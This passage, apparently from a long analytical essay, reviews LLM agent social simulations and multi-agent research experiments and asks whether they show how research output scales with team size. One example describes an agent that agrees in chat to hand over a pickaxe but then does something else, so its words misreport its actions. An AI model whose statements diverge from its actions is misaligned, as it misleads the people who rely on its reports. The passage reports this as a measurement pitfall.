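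The post also describes a hierarchy in which a queen delegates a task, such as crafting an iron pickaxe, to managers who delegate it to workers. One communication failure was enough to make the group drift further and further from the original goal.

Altera gives no figures for any of this, so nobody can calculate coordination overhead from it. The remark is still the project's most relevant one for forecasters, because it concerns progress in the game and comes from a company with a strong incentive to advertise the benefits of social agents. It may reflect Minecraft more than groups in general, though. A single agent can make an iron pickaxe, so conversation takes time and adds little. Agents on a research project too big for one of them would have less choice about communicating.

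### AgentSociety and OASIS

*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the daily lives of more than 10,000 agents that work, travel and shop in a city. Van Duijn and colleagues note that the simulation reached this scale by controlling the agents' behaviour more strictly. The agents had 5 million interactions with one another and with their surroundings, or about 500 each.

In the journal version of July 2026, Piao and colleagues apply the simulator to five issues: polarization, inflammatory messages, universal basic income, hurricanes and urban sustainability. They claim that its outcomes agree with real-world experiments. Such agreement would support using AgentSociety to study policy, but it has no bearing on how much a research team achieves, because the real experiments concern public opinion and everyday behaviour. The 5 million interactions are a count of activity, like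 the number of emails a company sends.

Yang and colleagues compared OASIS, their social-media simulator, with human data in two experiments. In one, they simulated the spread of 198 real Twitter posts, each among 100 to 700 users, using the users' actual profiles and connections. The number of users who reposted, and the largest number who did so at any one distance from the original poster, differed from the real figures by about 30 percent on average. The simulated chains of reposts were shorter than the real ones.

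The other comparison repeated an experiment on Reddit, in which comments start with one like, one dislike or neither. Agents and people reacted similarly to an initial like. After an initial dislike, people tended to vote the comment back up, while the agents tended to dislike it too. The simulation therefore failed to reproduce how Reddit users behave, but the result is still useful for studying agents, since those that review research and can see one another's verdicts might also copy a negative one. These agents ran on a small model, Llama 3 8B, so stronger ones may behave differently.

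Other OASIS results have no matching human data. In one experiment, 196 agents with cautious views discussed whether a fictional writer called Halen should risk attempting a great novel. At intervals, GPT-4o-mini compared their advice with what they had said at the start, and judged that it became more conservative.

The researchers then ran the discussion with 196 agents in total, with 10,196 and with 100,196, and collected advice from these same 196 agents each time. Estimating λ requires this kind of comparison. The advice looked more diverse in the larger groups and was rated more helpful, but the rating does not show how much more. Ten thousand extra agents may have made the advice slightly better or twice as good, and there is no outside standard for good advice to Halen.

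The run with a million ordinary agents lasted 60 time steps, or three simulated hours. Each ordinary agent had a 1 percent chance of becoming active at each step, so about 10,000 were active at a time. The chance that a given agent never became active was 0.99^60, or about 55 percent. Yang and colleagues counted how many of the run's 733,824 posts resembled the wording of one of four true news stories or a false version of it. On all four topics, more posts resembled the false version.

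They offer no human data for this result, which is a common gap. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) contrasts studies that replicate known findings with simulations of new phenomena, which often have no benchmark or human baseline.

### Why a narrated outcome has no rate

Estimating λ requires measuring what the village produced and running a lone villager for comparison, and the role experiment did neither. An agent that farms for ten minutes and then mines for ten might do as well as each of the specialists, in which case the division of labour added nothing, or it might do far worse. The role labels would be the same either way, so they are compatible with any value of λ.

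What an agent says can also differ from what it does. Ahn and colleagues give the example of an agent called Abby, whose harness uses separate calls to the model for speech and for action. When Bob asks for a pickaxe, the first call produces "Sure thing!", and the second sends Abby off to explore. Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have. Anyone who reads only the chat would record a successful handover, and a model that labels the chat probably would too. They would have to check Bob's inventory to find the mistake.

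Some narrated outcomes come with a rate of sorts, such as the number of converts Pastafarianism gained per hour. That rate measures how fast words spread, and an idea can be popular in a research organization without being correct. In OASIS, false stories prompted more posts than true ones.

The roles also do not show that agents can work out an efficient organization for themselves, because the model's training text already included such roles. Ahn and colleagues concede that their agents cannot simulate how social innovations such as democracy or money first arise, for the same reason. The results may also depend on the exact wording of the prompts.

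Project Sid could have run a more informative experiment with what it already had. It could have placed 1, 10 and 30 agents in the same village for the same length of time, with and without the module for tracking other agents, and counted the food and tools in their inventories. If output had differed, roles might have explained the difference, as they might in teams with a real task.

### Who is right about validation?

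Outside checks are scarce in this whole field. Of the 35 simulations that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, the 22 that relied mainly on believability include 15 with no objective check at all. Some of their developers only pointed to a resemblance with a familiar social pattern. (These counts are from the 2025 preprint; a journal version followed in 2026.)

Larooij and Törnberg put Project Sid among the loosest cases, in which developers merely watch the system and claim that it matches human behaviour. That is fair to the religion experiment but harsh on the tax experiment, whose controls show what caused the agents to pay more or less tax, although they don't show that people would have done the same.

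Most of the 35 studies relied on a single run, even though a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. None ran a sensitivity analysis to show which settings drive the result. Larooij and Törnberg criticize even careful comparisons for often testing the wrong feature. Researchers who simulate a social network usually want to know how users react to its algorithms, but they tend to check whether the simulated posts read like real ones.

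The review concludes that language models will probably worsen the old problems of agent-based modelling. A classic model such as Thomas Schelling's, in which simple preferences about neighbours produce segregation, is useful because anyone can see why it works. Language models are too opaque for that, and researchers have yet to show that they are accurate enough to be useful anyway.

At about the same time, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) defended simulations in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, while naming five faults: too little variety, bias, sycophancy, inner workings unlike a person's, and poor accuracy in unfamiliar settings. They think all five can be addressed, and they already recommend simulations for pilot studies and exploration, where a false lead does little harm.

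The best evidence Anthis and colleagues cite is a study of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4's predictions accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the experiments' effects, after correction for measurement error, compared with 84 percent for laypeople's predictions. The study did not report how well GPT-4 did on the effects that people found hard to predict, which Anthis and colleagues think would matter most for scientific discovery. In another study, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and built an agent from each interview. The agents reproduced people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

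The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The evidence Anthis and colleagues use to defend simulations concerns how individuals answer questions, and Larooij and Törnberg left out studies that generate survey answers because the agents in them don't interact. A researcher who wants to catch a badly worded question, or choose the most promising of ten messages before paying for a trial, can reasonably follow Anthis and colleagues, since the trial on people will expose any mistake. Claiming that a simulated society explains how a real one works requires the validation that the review found missing, because there is no such trial to expose mistakes.

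Anthis and colleagues describe a game in which each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more for picking exactly one less than the opponent. Language models almost always picked 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. For social scientists, such uniformity makes a simulated survey sample unrepresentative. Forecasters of AI research don't need agents that resemble people, but uniformity matters to them because it could lead hundreds of agents in a research team to try the same idea.

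## Do the results survive a change of prompt or a stronger model?

Most social simulations use one model and one of many possible wordings for each prompt. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues tested how much these choices matter. They ran a two-player game and a small social network on four models from different companies, 30 times per condition.

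### One persona in three formats

The game was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets 0.

Ye and colleagues gave every agent the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximize its payoff. They wrote it as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table, with the same content in each. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the prose. In DeepSeek V3.2, changing the format changed cooperation by about 1 point.

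Format also mattered against opponents that followed a fixed rule. Against one that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 agents given the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents given the prose. This is the largest possible gap, because defecting against such an opponent earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. The table agents must therefore have defected almost every time, and the prose agents almost never. A researcher who tried only one format could have concluded that GPT-5.2 is ruthless or that it is generous, depending on the format.

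In October, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) published a fuller analysis, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, between any two versions when two agents of the same model play each other. Differences in brackets may be due to chance.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
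|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | (9.0) | 8.8 |
| Format of the agent's memory | 6.2 | (2.7) | (13.8) | (1.0) |

The October study also compared single agents with pairs. Switching the prompt from prose to a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against fixed opponents, but by 75 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. Interaction also increased the effect by 46 points in Claude and 29 in Gemini, but reduced it by 9 in DeepSeek. The effect probably grows because agents respond to each other, so one early defection can set off retaliation for the rest of the game. Even thorough tests of a single agent therefore don't show how sensitive a team of such agents will be to changes in the prompt.

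### The same test on a social network

The social network had 100 agents with fixed opinions for or against regulating advanced AI. Over 15 rounds, active agents could post, repost, reply or do nothing, and they saw only their neighbours' posts. Ye and colleagues measured how far agents kept to others of the same opinion, and in May they varied five settings on GPT-5.2:

- With slightly more like-minded neighbours at the start, the share of interactions within the same camp rose from 46 to 54 percent. A further increase left it at 54.
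- The share was 76 percent when supporters of regulation held the best-connected positions, and 69 percent when opponents did.
- Showing agents ten posts at a time instead of five raised the share from 54 to 57 percent.
- Changing how often agents became active, or how many rounds they remembered, had no detectable effect.

In October, the number of posts no longer had a detectable effect on GPT-5.2, but the frequency of activity did. The settings with detectable effects therefore differed between two studies by the same team on the same model.

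The October study also rewrote the network personas from bullet points into prose. GPT-5.2 agents still chose the same type of action 99.7 percent of the time, but they directed it at the same target only 55 percent of the time. A standard measure of clustering by opinion, which ranges from −1 to 1, fell by 0.194. That change was larger than the 0.145 increase found in May between the least and the most like-minded starting networks.

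A simulation's results can be sensitive to its setup without being flawed. Ye and colleagues expect the shape of a network to affect who talks to whom, and a researcher can limit the conclusion to networks of a certain shape. But if the conclusion depends on whether the prompt uses bullet points, it is about the software rather than the simulated society.

### How much checking does a claim need?

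Ye and colleagues want researchers to check more as their claims get stronger. At the lowest level, where a simulation only suggests hypotheses, they should still show that the result doesn't come from a single prompt, run or model. To support a claim about mechanism, such as the claim that contact among like-minded users causes polarization, they need to vary the agents, their memory, the rules of interaction, the environment and the measurements. Policy claims need the most checking, because readers may mistake simulated effects for predictions.

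The proposal doesn't cover agent teams built to complete tasks, so it assigns no level to claims about research speed. By the same reasoning, though, "agents take on different roles" is a hypothesis, and "roles make a team faster" is a claim about mechanism. "A thousand agents would make a company's AI research eight times as fast" is a policy claim, because it predicts how a real institution will perform and governments may act on it. None of the 35 simulations that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed had the sensitivity analysis that even a claim about mechanism needs. Passing such an audit would only show that a result is stable enough to be worth comparing with reality.

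The results of a simulation of people shouldn't depend on how its prompt is formatted, because people don't run on prompts. In an automated research organization, the real agents do run on prompts, and if their task is checkable, a developer can try twenty versions and keep the one that scores best. A simulation that uses a single untested prompt may therefore understate what a well-tuned team could do.

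### Why large simulations use cheap models

Repeating a simulation with other models and prompts multiplies its cost, and large simulations are already expensive. The cost depends mainly on the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. On a fixed budget, a simulation with 1,000 times as many agents has only a thousandth as many tokens for each agent.

If the budget is 10 billion tokens, a hundred agents can use 100 million each. A hundred thousand agents get 100,000 each, about the length of a novel, and that allowance has to cover everything an agent reads and writes. A billion agents get 10 each, enough for one short sentence.

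With a model that costs a hundredth as much per token, the same budget gives each of the hundred thousand agents 10 million tokens, but the model is less capable, as in OASIS. An automated research organization also has a limited budget, but it can measure whether many cheap agents or a few good ones get more done, and choose whichever does. A simulation meant to show a large society has to keep the number of agents high.

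### A billion agents in a lookup table

Guan and colleagues' simulator, Light Society, reached a billion agents by replacing the language model in the main run with a distilled surrogate, a small model trained to imitate a larger one's answers. The experiment modeled how opinions spread, for example on whether AI automation will cause mass unemployment.

Each agent had one of 10,000 profiles drawn from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, so about 100,000 agents shared each profile. Each agent also held one of three opinions: agree, neutral or disagree. For every topic, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered about 400,000 prompts describing an encounter between an influencer and a listener, and gave the listener's opinion afterwards. Guan and colleagues trained the surrogate on these answers and used it to fill in a table for every possible encounter:

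10,000 influencer profiles × 10,000 listener profiles × 3 opinions × 3 opinions = 900 million entries

During the simulation, an encounter consisted of looking up one entry in this table.

Such an agent writes nothing and remembers only its current opinion. It can't respond to a good argument because the simulation contains no arguments. Two listeners with the same profile and opinion always react identically to the same influencer, so there are only 30,000 kinds of agent among the billion. None of them could read an experiment log or fix a bug. When Guan and colleagues simulated agents that remember conversations and talk freely, they used only 150.

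For studying only how opinions spread, the substitution seems reasonable. In a test with 10,000 agents, opinions followed similar curves whether the surrogate handled none, half or all of the encounters. But on the unemployment topic, five types of surrogate gave estimates of the share of encounters that change an opinion that were off by 9 to 19 percentage points. The researchers chose the type with the smallest error.

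They also emphasize how little the results vary between runs. Across five runs with a billion agents each, the shares of opinions differed by at most 0.006 percent of their size. But if 800 million listeners each picked one of the three opinions at random, the shares would still differ by only about 0.005 percent from run to run. With so many agents, random differences between individual choices average out whether or not the table is right.

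The "scaling laws" that Guan and colleagues report have a similar explanation. In a game where one agent decides how much money to entrust to another, the difference between younger and older agents became clearer as the population grew, just as a larger opinion poll gives more precise estimates. These laws describe statistical precision and are unrelated to the parallel exponent λ.

### The average persona

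Giving 10,000 agents different profiles does not guarantee that they will all behave differently. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, describe language-model agents as acting like an "average persona" that gives typical answers and omits most of the variation among real people. In one number-choosing game, GPT-4 and people both favoured 33, 50 and 66, but GPT-4 chose less popular numbers much more rarely than people did. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, trace the problem to training, which teaches models the mainstream pattern.

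Most of the 21 simulations that Wu and colleagues reviewed included a comparison with human data, but fewer than half included a measure of how much behaviour varied. In most of those, the agents varied less than people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports the same pattern in two models from different developers, so it isn't specific to one model.

A simulated group whose members vary too little can behave differently from a real one, even when the average is right. Wu and colleagues cite the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who studied people who join a riot once enough others have joined. Suppose that in a crowd of 100, one person will riot alone, the next needs one other rioter, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. If all 100 people need 50 others instead, the average is roughly the same, but nobody starts.

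Research also depends on variety. If a thousand agents all try the most obvious experiment, they produce only as much distinct evidence as a few independent agents would. Uniformity does no harm in routine work, such as running a fixed set of tests.

### Would a stronger model behave differently?

A simulation built on a budget model could show a failure that a stronger model would have avoided. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which compared 25 models in 38 games, suggests that this sometimes happens. Cooperation collapsed in OpenAI's small GPT-5 Mini and Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time. Anthropic's frontier models cooperated more often than its budget model, by about 30 percentage points.

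However, better models don't reliably cooperate more. Cooperation fell over successive generations of OpenAI's models and rose over generations of Google's. In competitive games, models from different companies behaved much more alike. Perhaps capable models converge on the best move when a game has one, while their training determines how generous they are. If so, improved models should make fewer errors of skill, such as misreading a colleague's message, but nobody can predict from capability alone how readily agents will share credit or processors.

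How closely models resemble people also varies with model size. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares models of different sizes on the 11-to-20 number game. As model size rose from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, the distance from the human pattern of choices shrank from 0.637 to 0.062, where 0 is a perfect match. No other measure improved so steadily, and on some measures the larger models were further from people.

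Apparent successes can also mislead. Li and colleagues placed 225 agents in nine residential blocks with 50 places each. Residents are best off in a half-full block, but they are better off in one slightly over half full than in one slightly under. The group does best with 25 residents in every block, yet an agent in an emptier block can gain by moving to a fuller one. Agents running on OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini mostly put their own comfort first, and became more altruistic when a shared message board let norms spread. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 favoured the group from the start, even when this left them worse off.

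If the researchers had used only Gemini, they might have concluded that agent societies solve such conflicts on their own. They also instructed each agent to consider the group's welfare as well as its own, which may have helped.

Newer models still differ from one another. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 kept cooperating with generous partners through the final round of a game, GPT-5.2 reliably defected, and Gemini 3 did one or the other depending on the situation.

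### What a result needs in order to carry over

A result is more likely to hold for future models if the effect has gone in the same direction across several model generations, companies and prompts. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) comes close to such a test. It applied an earlier experiment on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to four newer models and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Because the combinations share only four models, they amount to fewer than 12 independent tests, but they are stronger evidence than one model with one prompt.

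Another check is to replace the language model with simple rules. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated how AI companies, funders and regulators respond to benchmark scores. They tested whether keeping test questions secret narrows the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction. On 12 of 13 benchmarks, the direction of the effect was the same whether a language model or fixed rules made the companies' decisions. This suggests that the effect comes from how the researchers built the market, so a stronger model would probably not reverse it. A smaller comparison of market concentration gave opposite signs under the language model and the fixed rules. Dave and colleagues treat all these results as hypotheses.

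A takeoff forecast requires the size of the effect of adding agents as well as its sign. If ten agents outperform one in every model generation, more agents evidently help, but that is true whether λ is 0.3 or 0.7. Researchers would have to measure λ on the same task with each new generation. A forecaster could cautiously extend a trend of 0.30, 0.36 and 0.42 to the next models, but she would learn little from 0.30, 0.55 and 0.25 except that λ depends on the model.

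Knowing the cause of a result also helps in judging whether it would survive a stronger model. If a team is slow because its agents misunderstand one another, a better model may solve the problem. But replacing the agents with better models will not by itself shorten a three-month training run that the whole team is waiting for.

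## Do simulated scientific communities come closer to real research?

In some simulations of research, agents read papers, form teams, write abstracts, review one another's work and apply for grants, so they resemble an automated research organization more than the residents of a simulated town do. But in most of these simulations, the agents don't run experiments, and the scores measure the text they write.

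### Reconstructing papers that already exist

*RESEARCHTOWN* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) represents a research community as a graph. Its points are researchers and papers, and its lines show who wrote a paper, who could review it and which papers it cites. A language model first reads the abstracts of a researcher's papers and writes a profile of that researcher. It then plays the researchers writing a new paper. It uses their profiles and the abstracts of the papers they will cite to draft answers to five questions, such as what the problem is and what the approach and results are. Finally, it plays the reviewers, who list strengths and weaknesses and give a score.

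Yu and colleagues tested the simulator on 1,000 real papers, mostly from recent machine-learning conferences. They hid each paper and had GPT-4o-mini reconstruct it from its authors and reference list. Another model scored how similar the reconstruction and the hidden paper were in meaning, with 100 for a perfect match.

| What the model had to work with | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Neither authors nor references | 46.1 |
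| Authors' profiles | 55.2 |
| Abstracts of the cited papers | 65.3 |
| Both | 67.5 |

A draft written with no clues already scores 46, so the score of 67.5 is less impressive than it looks. Most of the improvement comes from the reference list, which people choose when they already know what the paper is about. The test therefore mainly shows that a model can infer a paper's content from its references.

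With only authors' profiles available, adding a second author raised the similarity from 49.0 to 52.7. The second author's earlier papers are one more clue to the hidden paper, so the team got better at guessing what somebody else had written. The increase doesn't measure how a team's output grows with its size, or whether a larger team discovers things faster.

Human raters also judged a sample of 40 papers. They rated the simulated papers slightly lower than the real ones for novelty (5.50 against 5.90 out of 10) and slightly higher for feasibility (7.98 against 7.85), although nobody had tried to carry out the research in the simulated ones. When agents combined too many fields, the output became incoherent. For example, one research question linked coded language in political speech to observation bias in studies of white dwarf stars.

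### A million scientists without a laboratory

Chen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Automation Can Become the Foundation of Next-Era Science of Science Research*, simulated a million scientists with agents that all ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. An agent picks collaborators, and the team discusses a topic, generates an idea, assesses its novelty and writes an abstract. Three other agents rate the abstract from 1 to 10. If it scores above 5, it enters a database where later teams can find it. A project takes at least 6 of the simulation's 40 time steps, and no stage involves data, code or an experiment.

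The simulation's team sizes are an input, which Chen and colleagues drew from a curve fitted to more than a million real papers published between 2002 and 2009. The simulation therefore can't show what team size agents would choose or which size works best.

Their measure of success is citations. A paper gains a citation whenever the database search returns it while another team is generating ideas, and the search ranks papers by how closely their text matches the query. A simulated citation therefore means that a paper's abstract resembles what another team is discussing.

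Chen and colleagues then checked whether simulated citations follow the same patterns as citations of real papers from 2010 and 2011. In both, papers by more ethnically diverse teams and by authors from higher-ranked universities were cited more. Real papers by teams from a wider range of institutions were also cited more, but this pattern was not statistically significant in the simulation. Even a perfect match would show only that the simulation reproduces who gets cited. The researchers call the system preliminary.

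### An idea that passes every review and then fails

Suppose an agent proposes to reorder a model's training data and claims that this cuts the computing power needed by 10 percent. The proposal reads much like a real paper on the same topic and gets a similarity score of 75. Three simulated reviewers find it novel and clearly written, and give it an average of 7 out of 10. It enters the database, and the search returns it 200 times because many teams are discussing training efficiency, which makes it an influential paper in the simulated community.

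Suppose somebody then trains one model with the new order and one without it, and both need the same computing power to reach the same error. The saving is zero, but this result would not change any of the earlier scores, because they all depend on the text. An abstract that reports a saving may differ by a single word from one that reports none, and a similarity measure would hardly distinguish them.

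Real ideas from language models have failed in much this way. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 experienced researchers and randomly assigned each one a research idea about language models to carry out. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could adjust details such as the choice of dataset, but not the proposed method. Expert reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from scored the finished projects, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with the ones other experts had given the ideas alone.

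| Average score out of 10 | Before the experiments | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas scored clearly higher. Afterwards they scored lower, though with only 43 projects this difference could be due to chance. The larger drop in scores for AI ideas is statistically significant. For most measures, the scores before and after were only weakly correlated, so reviewers could not predict very well from reading an idea how it would turn out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and stronger models may have better ideas, but those ideas will also need testing.

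*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) explains that developers often skip this step because no program can score a bare idea. Instead, they choose among ideas by a language model's ratings or by similarity to later papers. The paper cites evidence that ideas which models rate as more novel tend to fare worse in hindsight.

In some fields, AI systems no longer need to skip the experiment. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that turns hundreds of model-generated ideas into code and runs them in parallel on two problems in language-model training. On one of these problems, it ran more than 90 percent of the ideas from two Claude 4.5 models. This doesn't mean that the ideas worked, but each run produces a measured result that could show that a claimed saving is imaginary.

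### Careers, reviews and grants in one loop

*Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately leaves out discovery. Each agent, running on the mid-sized model Qwen3-32B, chooses one of 53 research directions, searches a collection of real computer-science papers from the matching year, and submits one of them as its own instead of writing a new one. Jin and colleagues chose this design so that factual errors in generated papers would not dominate the results.

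The simulation was designed to study the institutions around research. Each simulated year has six phases: agents choose directions and collaborators, submit papers, review them, learn the decisions, compete for grants, and decide whether to resubmit rejected work. In most experiments, an agent starts with a budget of about 100 units. A year of research costs 10, each resubmission costs 5, and a grant brings in 20. Agents that run out of money leave for good. Across 61 simulated worlds, more than 40,000 agents produced about 1.2 million reviews.

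One experiment tested what overloads reviewers. The baseline world had no newcomers and no resubmission, and the other worlds added one or both.

| World | Submissions in year 10 | Active researchers | Reviews per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 193 | 257 | 2.25 |
| Newcomers | 364 | 527 | 2.07 |
| Resubmission | 489 | 221 | 6.64 |
| Both | 867 | 475 | 5.48 |

Newcomers add submissions but also do their share of reviewing, so the load hardly changes. Resubmission roughly triples the load because the same papers are reviewed repeatedly. Every submission gets three reviews, so the last column can be calculated from the other two (3 × 489 / 221 = 6.64).

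Most of the increase also follows from the acceptance rate. If conferences accept 30 percent of submissions and authors resubmit every rejected paper until it is accepted, a paper needs 1/0.3, or about 3.3, submissions on average. At 20 percent it needs five. The simulation reached 2.78 submissions per new paper in year ten because some authors gave up. The agents' choices affect how many give up, but the direction of the effect is predictable without a language model. Each row also comes from a single simulated world, so there is no estimate of how much chance contributed.

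Other findings would have been harder to work out by hand:

- When Jin and colleagues allowed two papers per project instead of one, with a fixed number of grants, accepted papers rose by 63 percent. But the share of the original researchers still active after ten years fell from 39 to 24 percent, probably because fees for resubmitting the extra papers used up their budgets.
- Researchers who explored topics near their own expertise got 37 percent of their papers accepted, compared with 30 percent for those who moved to distant topics and 39 percent for those who stayed put. They were also the most likely to produce a highly cited paper.
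- Narrowly winning an early grant had no detectable effect on funding over the next three years. Funding still became more unequal, and about half of the researchers in the largest worlds dropped out within ten years.
- When reviewers could see the first author's institution and pseudonym, scores rose by 0.055 to 0.077 points on a five-point scale.

The 63 percent rise in accepted papers doesn't mean 63 percent more discoveries. Conferences in the simulation accept a fixed share of submissions, so more submissions lead to more acceptances whatever the papers contain. And people had written all of these papers before the simulation began.

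### When the rate of discovery is an input

*Scientific Liquidity Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates specialists alongside "arbitrageurs", agents meant to carry knowledge between fields, and counts their discoveries. In one run, 10 agents solved 134 of 510 problems over 100 steps, and in another, 18 agents solved 360 over 200 steps.

A "problem" here is an entry in a table with a field, a difficulty and a list of other problems that must come first. An agent solves it by choosing the action "research" and succeeding in a random draw. The probability is

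probability of success = 1 / (1 + 0.1 × cost) + bonus

up to a limit of 95 percent. At the standard cost of 10 and with no bonus, this is 50 percent. The researchers chose the formula, and with it the pace at which agents make discoveries.

The list of prerequisites determined the totals. Of the 510 problems, 150 cannot be solved because they belong to, or depend on, a loop of 13 problems that are prerequisites for one another. The larger group solved all of the remaining 360. The smaller group had specialists in only three of the five fields and solved every problem solvable within those three.

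The number of papers can't be used to estimate λ here, because coded probabilities determine which attempts at publishing succeed and the two groups covered different fields. The 10 agents published 0.68 papers per step and the 18 agents 1.37, which gives an exponent of about 1.2. In a real research community, this would mean that researchers become more productive as their number grows, but in this simulation it reflects the program's settings.

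Wu and colleagues instead conclude that the bottleneck is verifying results rather than producing them, because no attempt to replicate a paper succeeded. But the runs recorded only six attempts, and random draws again decided the outcomes. In the researchers' own reference calculation, the attempts' chances of success ranged from 0 to 32 percent. With those chances, all six would fail about 37 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence even about this model.

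### A research lab with real targets

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on its family of open language models, describes the most interesting case, a simulated lab that mixes role-play with checkable tasks. The lab's agents write and run code.

Each world has ten researchers, each with a name, a temperament, a writing style and a discipline, such as computational physics. They work in private folders and share a public board of about 1,500 open problems in mathematics, statistics, materials science and scientific computing. The first accepted paper on a problem closes it, so anyone else working on it has been scooped. A second board has about 870 tasks in which agents improve an existing method. The same model, Kimi K3, plays the researchers, the game master, the conference referee and the journalists, students and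 skeptics who make up the public on a simulated social network.

| Part of the lab | What decides the outcome | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to an open problem | An automatic check | Checkable |
| Improvement of a method | A measured score, compared with a baseline and a target | Checkable |
| Whether a paper properly derives its answer | Kimi K3 as referee | Role-play |
| Public attention | Kimi K3 as the public | Role-play |
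| Deals over money and co-authorship | The agents, within the game's rules | Role-play |

The method tasks are the closest to AI research. Suppose a program starts with an error of 20 percent and the target is 15 percent. In the tasks' original scoring, an agent that cuts the error to 17 percent has covered three of the five points and scores (20 − 17) / (20 − 15) = 0.6. The agent can't raise this score by writing a more persuasive report.

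Still, these problems are small. Each has a ten-minute limit and runs without the specialized processors used to train large models. The builders also ran a solution to each problem to confirm that one exists. Researchers at an AI company don't know in advance whether their target is attainable, and a single experiment may take them months.

The role-play also affects how agents organize. Researchers can win by reaching a set amount of paper credit, but also through method improvements, money or public attention. A sole author earns a paper's full value w, while co-authors share 2.2w. An agent who finishes a paper alone in 10 hours earns 0.1w per hour. Two agents who need 20 hours between them for the same paper earn 0.11w per hour of labour, although they have used twice as much of it. Frequent co-authorship in this lab would therefore not show that working together is efficient. A second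 version of the lab resembles an automated research organization much more closely. It removes the competition, and the agents share the goal of bringing every method task to its target, divide the work by expertise and pass on partial results early.

The K2 Team built the lab to produce training data, not to measure research speed. It wanted its models to learn from agents racing for priority, sharing code and splitting up work, none of which appears in recordings of agents working alone. The team used about 730 million tokens from 380 runs in the middle stage of training. Almost half of these tokens came from the simulated public. Whether ten agents get more done than one hardly matters for producing training data, and the report's account of the lab gives neither a solve rate nor a comparison between team sizes.

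### What a research organization could learn

Simulated communities can help people see the consequences of a rule before they adopt it. An automated research organization also needs rules for who checks which results and what happens to rejected work. In Science Utopia, the reviewing load per researcher barely changed when newcomers joined. If this held for a team of AI agents, reviewing would take up a fixed share of each agent's time, lowering output without changing λ. But the load stayed nearly constant because of the rule that each submission gets three reviews. If agents had to compare each new result with every other result from that year, the load per agent would grow with the team, and λ would fall.

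Findings about the reviewers may carry over more directly, because an AI organization's reviewers would also be language models. One example is the slight preference for papers with a visible author. Jin and colleagues found it in only one model, but a developer could run the same test on its own reviewing agents or hide the authors from them.

A forecaster can't use any such rule to estimate how fast a community makes discoveries. Simulations that borrow finished papers or draw successes at random contain no information about that speed, however large they are. The K2 lab could provide some evidence if its builders gave cooperating teams of different sizes the same time on the method tasks and counted the targets each team reached.

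## How does output grow when many agents share a task with a checkable result?

Several research groups have given the same task to teams of different sizes and used a program to score the results. Unlike simulated societies, these experiments measure output at each team size, and one tested teams of up to 1,024 agents.

### Rebuilding software with up to 1,024 agents

In *Agensh* (2026), Zhan, Song and colleagues at Microsoft Research set teams of agents to rebuild five existing programs from scratch. Each team could run the original program but not read its source code, and had six hours, without internet access, to write a program that behaved the same way. A hidden test suite measured how much of the original's behaviour the new program reproduced. The five programs are the hardest of the 200 in ProgramBench, a software-engineering benchmark. They include the video converter FFmpeg, the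 programming language PHP and the document converter pandoc. The original pandoc has about 104,000 lines of code and PHP has 2.8 million.

All agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong OpenAI model from 2026. Within a team, the prompts differed only in the agent's ID number, and there was no manager. Each agent repeated a loop of five steps:

1. It reads the goal, the current state of the code and the other agents' notes.
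2. It chooses a part of the job and announces it as a "claim" on a shared board. If two claims overlap, the agents settle the matter by direct message.
3. It writes code in its own copy of the project, and posts discoveries and failed attempts on the board.
4. It runs the original program and its own version on the same inputs and compares the results.
5. It merges its code into the shared version, resolves any conflicts and starts again.

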